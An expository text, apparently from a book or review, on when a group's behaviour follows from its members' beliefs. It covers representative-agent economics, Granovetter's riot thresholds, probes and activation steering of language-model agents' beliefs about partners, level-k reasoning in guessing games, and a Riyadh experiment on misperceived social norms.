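One consumer with income $M$ would spend exactly what Anna and Ben spend together on each good if she first bought 36.9 units of fuel and then spent 65% of her remaining income on food. Anna and Ben therefore have a representative, whose purchases match their joint purchases at all prices at which Anna can afford her 30 units of fuel. In the table, food costs £1 and fuel £8 in situation *a*, and these prices are swapped in situation *b*. With $f$ for food and $h$ for fuel, utility is $f^{0.8}(h-30)^{0.2}$ for Anna, $f^{0.5}h^{0.5}$ for Ben and $f^{0.65}(h-36.9)^{0.35}$ for the representative.

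| | Situation *a* | Situation *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each person | £320 | £330 |
| Anna buys | 64 food, 32 fuel | 30 food, 90 fuel |
| Ben buys | 160 food, 20 fuel | 20.6 food, 165 fuel |
| Anna's utility | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| Ben's utility | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Representative's utility | 87.1 | 84.4 |

Anna and Ben both prefer *b*, but the representative prefers *a*. When fuel is expensive, Anna's first 30 units use up three quarters of her income. The representative's 36.9 units use up less than half of its income, so expensive fuel affects it much less. A government that considered only the representative's preferences would choose *a*, against the wishes of everyone it governs. Data on total purchases would not reveal the mistake, because the representative accounts for those totals perfectly.

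The last of the four objections is that a failed test of a representative-agent model is hard to interpret. The theory of individual behaviour may be wrong, or the only error may be treating the country as one individual. In the 1980s, for example, economists were puzzled that total consumption in the United States reacted less to changes in income than the standard theory of a forward-looking consumer predicted. They responded by giving the representative consumer increasingly strange habits, such as worrying about how its income would change over a very long horizon. Kirman points to a simpler answer, a 1991 model by Richard Clarida in which people of different ages save for retirement. Each person follows the standard theory, and their total consumption is as smooth as the real figures.

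Differences between people can make a group more regular than its members, so Kirman does not conclude that groups are unpredictable. If everyone abruptly stops buying a good at the same price, total demand collapses at that price, but if people stop at different prices, total demand declines smoothly. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, preferences are so widely spread that the equilibrium is unique and stable even if individuals maximise nothing and only keep within their budgets. A group can therefore look sensible even if none of its members are, and we should not infer its members' reasoning from its behaviour. Kirman wanted economists to study people who deal directly with each other, and he later built such a model based on how ants recruit one another to food.

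### A crowd and its average

In all these markets, people affect each other only through prices. An average member can represent the group even less well when people watch each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by imagining 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

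The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. With one person rioting, the person with threshold 1 joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, and the riot ends with one participant.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A hundred copies of the average member would not riot, since each would wait for about fifty others to begin. Predicting from the average member therefore gives 0 rioters for both crowds, when the true numbers are 100 and 1. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

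To get from thresholds to outcomes in general, let $F(x)$ be the fraction of the crowd with a threshold of at most $x$, now written as a fraction of the crowd too. If a fraction $r(t)$ is rioting at one moment, then at the next it will be

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)],$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. While the spread is small, hardly anyone riots. As the standard deviation grows, the number of rioters creeps up to about six, and then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The average is 25 the whole time. The jump has the same origin as the sudden fall in the price of apples, since in both cases a gradual change removes the equilibrium at which the group had been resting.

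Thresholds are response rules, not partner models. A person with a threshold of 2 only has to count how many others have acted, and he needs no idea of what they believe or want. His threshold also doesn't show what he wants to happen. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not much want to break the law but could not say so without losing face. An observer who saw only their actions would conclude that they all approved of stealing cars.

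The example doesn't show how often real groups are this fragile. If a hundred people gather at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common, Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that nobody riots, because nobody present has a threshold of 0, and a 14% chance that exactly one person does, because nobody has a threshold of 1 to join them. Two identical cities could therefore have very different histories by luck alone. However, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such groups less sensitive to small changes in who is present. Presumably this is because somebody with a threshold of 2 will sometimes join a single rioter, which closes the gap that stopped the second crowd. The example is so fragile partly because the people in it never depart from their thresholds.

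David Dozier tested the threshold model on data about when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. Above that it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics may have been measured after the women had made their decisions, so the success is less impressive than it looks. But the pattern makes sense, because rough knowledge of the thresholds is of little use when the outcome depends on exactly how they are distributed.

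### When the average is nearly enough

A model economy that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied in 1998 is a strong example in favour of averages. Its many households differ in wealth and in their luck at finding work. To decide how much to save, each household has to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on how much all the others save. In principle, it needs to know the wealth of every other household. Krusell and Smith let households forecast using only average wealth and a rule for how that average changes, and the forecasts were almost perfect.

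The result depends on how households in the model save. All but the very poor save nearly the same fraction of an extra pound, so moving money between them has almost no effect on total saving. This means Gorman's condition nearly holds among the households that own most of the wealth. The result is specific to that economy and does not justify averaging in general. Even in the same model, the average is no longer enough if a tax moves wealth directly from some households to others. It can also fail in later models where households hold some of their wealth in a form that is hard to spend, such as a house, because a wealthy family may then still spend every extra pound at once.

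Many economists now work with such heterogeneous-agent models, which contain a distribution of households instead of a single representative one. These models still derive the behaviour of the economy from the decisions of individuals, as Lucas wanted, so economists could give up the representative agent without giving up methodological individualism.

### Averages and full lists

The objections to the representative agent apply to averages, and they leave open whether describing every member individually would be enough to explain the group's behaviour. An observer who knew every consumer's tastes and possessions could calculate the excess demand for apples exactly, and an observer who knew all 100 thresholds could tell the two crowds apart.

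Even so, both observers rely on information that is not on their lists. The full list of consumers gives three possible prices for apples, and to tell which one will result, the observer also has to know where the price starts and how it moves. Kirman notes that the standard theory has no one to move the price, because everyone in it takes prices as given.

The observer in the square assumes that everybody sees everybody else and gives them equal weight. Granovetter considers a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. Suppose instead that he knows 20 of the people there, that 15 of these are rioting, and that a friend counts for as much as two strangers. He then reacts as if 63 people out of 120 were rioting, which is 52.5%, and joins in. Granovetter also simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from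 0 to 99, where all 100 people had joined when everyone counted equally. With the same thresholds, the most common result for most of the settings he tried was a riot of one person.

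## Can an agent's model of its partners be read from its activations, and does it drive action?

Granovetter could list every threshold in his crowd because the crowd was hypothetical. In a real crowd, an observer has to infer what people expect of each other from what they say and do. With language-model agents, a researcher who runs the model can look more directly, by recording its activations as it decides. These recordings help to explain a group's behaviour only if an observer can read the agents' partner models in them and the agents act on those models. The evidence that partner models can be read is much better than the evidence that agents act on them.

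### Training a probe

In early work on this, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs about other people in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The method has five steps:

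1. Add a statement to the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and feed both to the model without asking anything.
2. Record the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). Zhu and colleagues used the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each head gives a list of numbers $x$.
3. Label each example twice, once for whether the statement is true as far as Noor knows and once for whether it is true in fact. The labels agree if she saw the swap, so only the stories in which she missed it can separate them.
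4. For each head and each kind of label, choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\hat{y} = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ is close to 1 when the label is "true" and close to 0 when it is "false". The language model itself stays the same.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on new stories.

Many attention heads encoded the facts. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports heads of this kind in a model that takes video input, tested in a simple grid world.

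A probe can score well without detecting a belief, so researchers add controls. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it still beats chance on new stories, its accuracy comes from something other than the belief. Another is to train the same kind of classifier on the raw facts in the prompt, without the language model. If that classifier does equally well, the probe may only be reading a copy of the input.

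Even a probe that passes both checks may find information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model answered questions about the stories. In the heads with the best probes, they replaced $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha s\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a direction taken from a probe, $s$ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Pushing towards "true for the character" alone did almost nothing. The direction that worked came from a probe trained on both labels together, and it stood for "true for the character but false in fact". The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes.

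| | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, belief push | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The Mistral result is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe found. The DeepSeek result is less convincing because the model's answers improved when the character had missed the change but got worse when she had seen it, and it got both versions right about as often as before. The intervention seems mostly to have made DeepSeek favour whichever answer contradicted the facts.

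Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they derived from these questions to questions about what the character would do next. When she had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. However, Mistral was predicting the character's action rather than choosing its own.

### How a model keeps track of who believes what

A probe shows that information is present, but not how the model produced it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B works out what characters in a story believe, and did similar analyses of two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee".

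The researchers also ran the model on a second story and copied activations at the final token from that run into the run on the original story. The correct answer to the second story was "tea", the first drink mentioned in it. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to the original story from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink mentioned in the original. So in those layers the model seems to hold something like "the first drink mentioned", and it retrieves the drink itself a few layers later. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. In stories with an added statement that one character can watch the other, a further lookback brings in information about the character being watched.

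The model therefore seems to put together a character's belief when a question calls for it, so an observer has to know where to look. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows that a probe can point to the wrong place. Models were given sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". At the colour words, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could tell perfectly whether a colour came from the belief or from reality. But the part of the activations that controls the answer at those same words did not separate the two. An edit trained there to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about reality, with roughly 90% of its full strength.

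A different component, at the end of the question, selected between belief and reality. When Steele and colleagues removed it from ordinary runs of another model, OLMo-2, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. So the first probe had found real information, but only the interventions showed that this information did not decide the answer at that point.

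According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable in larger models, but are still more sensitive to irrelevant details of the prompt than representations of the facts are. *Mechanist* (2026) describes separate attention heads for the model's own perspective and the other person's. It links poor coordination between them to two kinds of error, in which either the model's own knowledge overrides the other person's belief or that belief distorts the model's judgement of the facts.

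### Reading an opponent

Anna and Noor are fictional characters, and the model gains nothing by understanding them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) instead studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played games against others. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who mixes the two in fixed proportions. The other games are a three-player poker game with twenty cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player does not know the secret word and the rest try to work out who it is.

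The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it chose its action, and also asked the model about the same hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four cases out of five, including the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method. An observer who relies on what agents say about their opponents will therefore often underestimate how much information the agents have.

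The control with raw inputs gave a mixed result. A simple predictor trained on the list of past moves did nearly as well as the probe at identifying the opponent's strategy, so the probe may be detecting little more than a tally of As and Bs. A tally can still be a partner model, since fictitious play requires nothing more. The same predictor did hardly better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, so the model must have computed something from the inputs in those cases.

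It's less clear that the probes read *beliefs*. Sobotka and colleagues trained them to predict the true hidden fact, and define the model's belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover. Zhu and colleagues used labels for what a character should believe, given what she saw. Neither label records what the model itself believed. If a probe gives the wrong card, the model may be wrong about its opponent, or the probe may have misread a model that was right. This seriously limits the use of probes to forecast a group's behaviour, because two agents can fail to coordinate when one has a false partner model, and an observer can predict that failure only by reading the false model accurately.

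The probed beliefs also became less accurate as the task got harder. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played A, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each opponent had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds (chance was 50%).

Belief updates also became less accurate as the repeated game went on. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, then by Bayes' rule, seeing an A should double the odds on the first type. Early in the game, Llama's probed beliefs moved by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates had become too small. A probe checked only on short games may therefore be unreliable on long ones.

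### From belief to action

To test whether these beliefs affect play, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activations towards a different belief about its opponent. They then compared its choices with those it makes when the opponent actually fits that belief. In the repeated game, the shift brought the two sets of choices closer together in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. With gpt-oss in poker, it did hardly better than chance. The beliefs therefore have a weak influence on action, at least in the repeated game.

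The study also measured how much better the models could have played by acting on their decoded beliefs. Suppose a model's decoded belief is that its opponent will play A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If action A earns the model 2 points against A and 8 against B, and action B earns it 5 and 3, then A has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 3.8$ and B has one of $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 3 = 4.4$, so the model should play B. Choosing actions this way would have raised the models' expected payoff in about 95% of games. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play 100, Llama scored 34, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored more than 97.

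The 95% figure is weaker evidence against partner models than it sounds. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. If they are independent, then in half of such games a player has one action that gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and needs no partner model to find it. A model that plays badly in those games is failing at something simpler than using its beliefs. Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. When the best action was called A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave it much less when it was called B. Swapping the labels showed that the bias followed the letter and not the order in which the prompt listed the actions.

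Models can also play well without a readable belief about their opponent. In a third version of the two-opponents task, the prompt described the opponents only by their payoffs, and the probes were least accurate, sometimes no better than chance. The larger models still chose the best response more often than in the version where the probes were most accurate. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models reacted directly to the past moves and the payoffs, without first deciding which type of opponent they faced. If so, an observer would need the response rule to predict the models, and would find very little by searching for a partner model.

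Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, propose a measure of how far an action departs from what the agent's beliefs recommend. Let $q$ be the decoded belief, a probability for each possible state $s$ of the world, and let $v(s,a)$ be the value that the agent puts on the result of action $a$ in that state. The belief-action gap of the chosen action is

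$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[v(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[v(s,a)].$$

In the example above, an agent that played A would have a gap of $4.4 - 3.8 = 0.6$.

One test of this measure used gpt-oss-20b, alone in a small maze with a key and a locked door. The decoded beliefs were therefore about the agent's surroundings, but the measure would also work for beliefs about partners. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its decoded beliefs was 0.467 when it had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes identified the agent's exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer.

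The size of the gap is hard to trust because the researchers had to infer the agent's values from its actions. The agent had four actions to choose from, and the inferred values predicted its choice in new states only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. Errors in the inferred values probably account for some of the gap, especially before reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to the activations produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct had a much larger effect. The model switched every time if its confidence in its first choice had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if its confidence had been 95% or more. They rightly warn that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores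 the information, since other edits might work. In a different setting, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that editing a model's estimate of a hidden state changes its predictions of what comes next, while random edits do not. But that task involved only prediction, and a model that predicts well may still choose actions poorly.

### Writing the partner model down

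Because agents respond so strongly to text, a designer can put the partner model in the prompt. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Each agent kept a written profile of every opponent and read these profiles before each decision. A profile contained scores for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, a short description, and a reason for the latest update.

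The researchers then changed one score, kept the rest of the situation fixed and ran each condition 50 times. Changing the opponent's aggressiveness altered the agent's action at a rate of 0.26, and 89% of the shifts went in the expected direction. The figures for risk tolerance were 0.27 and 88%. They also reran unaltered decisions and concluded that ordinary variation between runs could not explain the pattern.

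The right action often stays the same when the opponent changes, since a player with an excellent hand should bet against almost anyone. A rate of 0.26 therefore does not mean that beliefs about opponents govern a quarter of an agent's play. The test may also understate the effect because it left the written description unchanged, so an agent could read a low score for aggressiveness next to a description of a reckless player.

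TriEx gives the clearest evidence here that a partner model can drive an agent's actions, but that model is a written profile in the agent's prompt. TriEx does not show that an agent without such a profile forms a partner model in its activations and acts on it. The agents soon agreed about which opponents were aggressive, which anyone can see from the betting, but they disagreed about which were tolerant of risk. "High risk tolerance" in two agents' profiles may therefore not mean the same thing.

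### Beliefs about beliefs

In Lewis's meeting problem, each person has to consider what the other expects of them. Researchers know much less about how models represent such second-order beliefs. Steele and colleagues have preliminary results on questions of the form "What does Anna think Ben thinks?" The model seems to store the colour in the same place as for a first-order belief and to use a separate component to select it. Each of these two results comes from only one model.

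Correct answers to nested questions are weak evidence. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) notes that the number of nested beliefs in a question doesn't show how many separate events one must track to answer it. It cites a 2023 study in which some deeply nested questions had shortcuts, and performance dropped sharply once the researchers blocked those shortcuts. Li and colleagues' negotiators predicted each other's beliefs well, but we know this only from their answers, and nobody checked whether those predictions affected their offers.

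### What partial control is worth

Most of this work uses open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, partly because companies do not share the activations of their best closed models with outsiders. *CoSToM* (2026) describes studies of the mechanisms behind machine theory of mind as scarce and mostly diagnostic. Stronger models may act on their beliefs more reliably. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs and its play largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

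Reading an agent's model of its partner is useful even if that model only partly drives action. If two agents fail to coordinate, an observer can check whether one of them misjudged the other, or judged it correctly but did not act on that judgement. These failures look the same from outside but need different repairs. To forecast behaviour, the observer also has to measure how often each belief leads to each action.

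Suppose two agents who want to meet can each go to place A or place B. Both are biased toward the letter A, so each goes where it expects the other with probability 0.9 if that place is A but only 0.6 if it is B. They choose independently. An observer who knows only their beliefs will predict a certain meeting if they expect the same place and a certain miss if they expect different ones. The actual probability of meeting is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ if both expect B, $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ if one expects A and the other B, and $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ if both expect A. Agreeing on B therefore makes a meeting only ten percentage points more likely than disagreeing does, while agreeing on A makes it forty points more likely. Reading the beliefs of a thousand such pairs would not improve the forecast, because agents that run the same model share the same bias and their errors do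 not cancel.

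## If every agent's beliefs about the others were known, would the outcome follow?

Probes measure some beliefs incorrectly, and agents fail to act on some of their beliefs. Suppose instead that an observer knows exactly what every agent believes about the others, and that the agents all act once, simultaneously, each doing what is best given its beliefs. The observer could forecast the outcome well for some groups, even though the agents are wrong about each other, but in other groups a small difference in beliefs about beliefs about beliefs can change what everybody does.

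### The guessing game

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason like that guesses 22, two-thirds of 33. Another step of this reasoning gives 15, and further steps bring the guess closer to zero. Everyone guessing zero is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is best given the others'.

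In the classic experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the guesses clustered near the numbers that one, two and three steps of reasoning give. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) sorts players by the steps that appear in their messages to a team mate. A player who expects everybody to choose about 50 to 55, and so suggests 35, has taken one step, and a player who adds that the others will work this out too has taken two.

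Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, turned these steps into a model of a whole group. They assume that the share of players who take $k$ steps follows a Poisson distribution, $f(k) = e^{-\tau}\tau^k/k!$, where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Players who take no steps choose at random. All the others know the relative numbers of players who take fewer steps than they do, but don't realise that anyone thinks as far as they do or further. A player who takes $k$ steps therefore guesses

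$$s_k = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)\,s_h}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)}.$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, 22% of players choose at random, 33% take one step, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. One-step players guess 33.3. Two-step players expect a mix of random and one-step players whose guesses average 40, so they guess 26.7. Three-step players guess 23.9, and further steps hardly lower the guess. The average guess for the whole group is 33.5.

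Everybody in this group expects too high an average. One-step players expect 50, two-step players 40 and three-step players 35.9. An observer who knows these beliefs still gets the average right, just as an observer could predict a missed meeting from two partner models that were both wrong. The exact form of the beliefs also matters less than one might think. If each player instead believes that everyone else takes exactly one step fewer, the average only falls to 30.3. (*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats these two versions as the ends of a scale.)

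Camerer and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each group to match its average guess, so it's no surprise that the model reproduces the averages. The spread of the guesses is a fairer test because they didn't use it to choose $\tau$.

| Group | People | Average guess | Fitted $\tau$ | Standard deviation, actual | Standard deviation, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
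| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 9.2 |

The model does well for the executives and the students but badly for the game theorists, whose most common guess was zero. A real forecast requires choosing $\tau$ in advance. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5, which gives a prediction of 33.5 for every group. Of the ten groups in their data that played the two-thirds game with more than three players, the prediction is within five points of the result for four and 14 points too high for the game theorists. It is closer than the equilibrium of zero for all ten. So a general estimate of how far people reason is enough for a rough forecast, but a better one requires measuring the group in question.

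When two players each try to guess two-thirds of their average, the lower number always wins because the target is always closer to it, so zero is the best guess whatever a player believes about the partner. In Camerer and colleagues' model, everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning chooses zero. Real players chose zero more often with two players than with three, but far less often than the model predicts, and 24 students at Pasadena City College averaged 54. Knowing exactly what those students believed about their partners would not have helped to predict their guesses, because they had the wrong rule for turning beliefs into guesses.

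### Filling a market without talking

Wrong beliefs keep the group away from equilibrium in the guessing game, but in other games they bring it close. In one of these, a market has room for a fraction $d$ of the players. Those who enter earn 1 each if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, while those who stay out earn 0.5. People who cannot communicate come very close to filling the market exactly, a result that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote "looks like magic" to a psychologist.

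The same model accounts for much of the close match between entry and capacity. Suppose there is room for 30% of a large group, and $\tau$ is again 1.5. Random players enter half the time. One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out. Two-step players take both kinds into account, expect only 20% to enter, and so enter. Three-step players expect 45% and stay out, as does everyone who thinks further. Altogether 36% enter. With room for 70%, the same reasoning gives 64%. Experiments also find slightly too many entrants in small markets and too few in large ones.

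The market nearly fills because the players' mistakes differ. If every player took two steps of reasoning, they would all enter. To predict the outcome, an observer needs to know how many players hold each belief, but not which players hold it.

### Language models as players

A population of language models may lack this variety. If a hundred copies of one model all take two steps of reasoning, each expects an average of 33 and guesses 22, so the average is 22.

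A model's guess should also depend on whom it thinks it is playing. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) bases the finding in its title on the two-thirds game, and *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people have a similar view of LLMs. A player who expects people to take one step of reasoning should guess 22 against them, but zero against opponents it believes are perfectly rational. A forecast for a mixed group based only on games among people may therefore get the average guess wrong.

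It's hard to tell whether a model reasons about the other players at all, because descriptions of this game are common in its training text. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses single rounds of the two-player version partly for this reason. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguises the game's description before comparing models with 132 students and 130 professionals. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that a model recognises the kind of game and retrieves a suitable depth of reasoning, instead of working one out from the details. If this is right, a model can guess 22 without representing anything about the other players, and a researcher would be wrong to infer a partner model from that guess.

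### What Saudi men thought their neighbours thought

Experimenters can test more directly whether beliefs about others affect a group by changing those beliefs. The best opportunities are cases of pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold a view but act against it because they wrongly think most others don't share it.

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and a typical participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

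The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man could then either take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Of the men who saw their group's answers, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who didn't. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, among whom the rate was 34% with the information and 21% without it. Among men who had overestimated support, the rate was 31% without the information and barely different with it, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

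Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by telephone. In the group that had seen the figures, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% in the other group. The shares whose wives had interviewed for a job were 5.8% and 1.1%. The shares whose wives worked outside the home were 9.4% and 7.4%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

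The men do not seem to have overstated their support much to please the researchers. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of them a way to answer that concealed their individual opinions. Support was 80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found mostly the same underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, though the pattern was different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

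The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about others can keep a group in a state that few of its members want. An observer who knew only the men's private opinions would have expected far more of their wives to be working outside the home. But correcting the men's beliefs didn't fully determine their choices, since two-thirds of those who saw the figures still took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted another job, since about 65% already had one, usually at home. To forecast how many men will sign up, an observer needs to know both what they think their neighbours' opinions are and how strongly they respond to those opinions.

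Knowing the men's beliefs also doesn't explain why so many of them were wrong. In a further survey, misperceptions were small among men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and large among those who rarely did. Who talks to whom about what may therefore explain most of the error.

### Beliefs all the way up

A Saudi man might also wonder what his neighbours think *he* thinks of working women. An agent's full belief hierarchy contains its beliefs about the situation, its beliefs about the others' beliefs about the situation, and so on without end. Game theorists make this infinite list manageable with an idea John Harsanyi had in the 1960s. They assign each player a "type", which includes probabilities for the other players' types. Those types include probabilities too, so one type contains the whole hierarchy.

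Belief hierarchies can be used to work out which actions are possible if everybody is rational, everybody expects everybody to be rational, and so on. These actions are called rationalizable, a notion that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced separately in 1984. You find them by first crossing out every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the others. You then cross out every action that is a best response only if somebody else might take an action already crossed out, and repeat this step until there is nothing left to cross out.

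In the guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to match two-thirds of the average. No sensible player goes above 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If nobody goes above 67, nobody should go above 44, and then nobody should go above 30. Repeating this reasoning rules out every number except zero. But in Lewis's meeting problem, it rules out no places, because each place is best for someone who expects the other person there. Two perfectly rational people can therefore miss each other, even if each has a sound reason for choosing their place.

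An observer who can read which place each agent expects the other to choose can still forecast whether they meet. Higher-order beliefs matter when the observer wants to know why an agent expects place A, or can read only the agent's beliefs about the situation and must infer what it expects the other to do. For example, a probe that reveals which cards a poker player expects an opponent to hold does not show what the player expects the opponent to do with them.

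### When beliefs form an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players have to know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player gives to the others' actions a "conjecture", and say that a player knows something if the player gives it probability 1. Something is mutually known if everybody knows it. It is common knowledge if everybody also knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

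Two players' conjectures about each other's actions form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, both conjectures, and that both players are rational. Suppose the players are Rowena and Colin, and Colin thinks Rowena might choose a certain action. He knows her payoffs, what she expects him to do, and that she is rational, so this action must be a best response to what she expects. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

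The players' *conjectures* form the equilibrium, but their actions need not. Suppose Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to go to A or B, and each knows that the other thinks so. This satisfies all the conditions. But A and B are equally good for both of them, so they may both go to A, both go to B, or go to different places. An observer who knew all their beliefs of every order still could not predict which. Such ties always arise in a mixed equilibrium, in which the players know each other's conjectures but are unsure of each other's actions.

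The conditions are also demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. Most partner models are much less accurate, and even Li and colleagues' negotiating models often got their partner's stated belief wrong. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so players may also happen to reach an equilibrium while knowing very little.

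### Two partners at once

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* criticises the common prior and finds this sort of justification for Nash equilibrium unsatisfying. Each conjecture must also cover combinations of the other players' actions.

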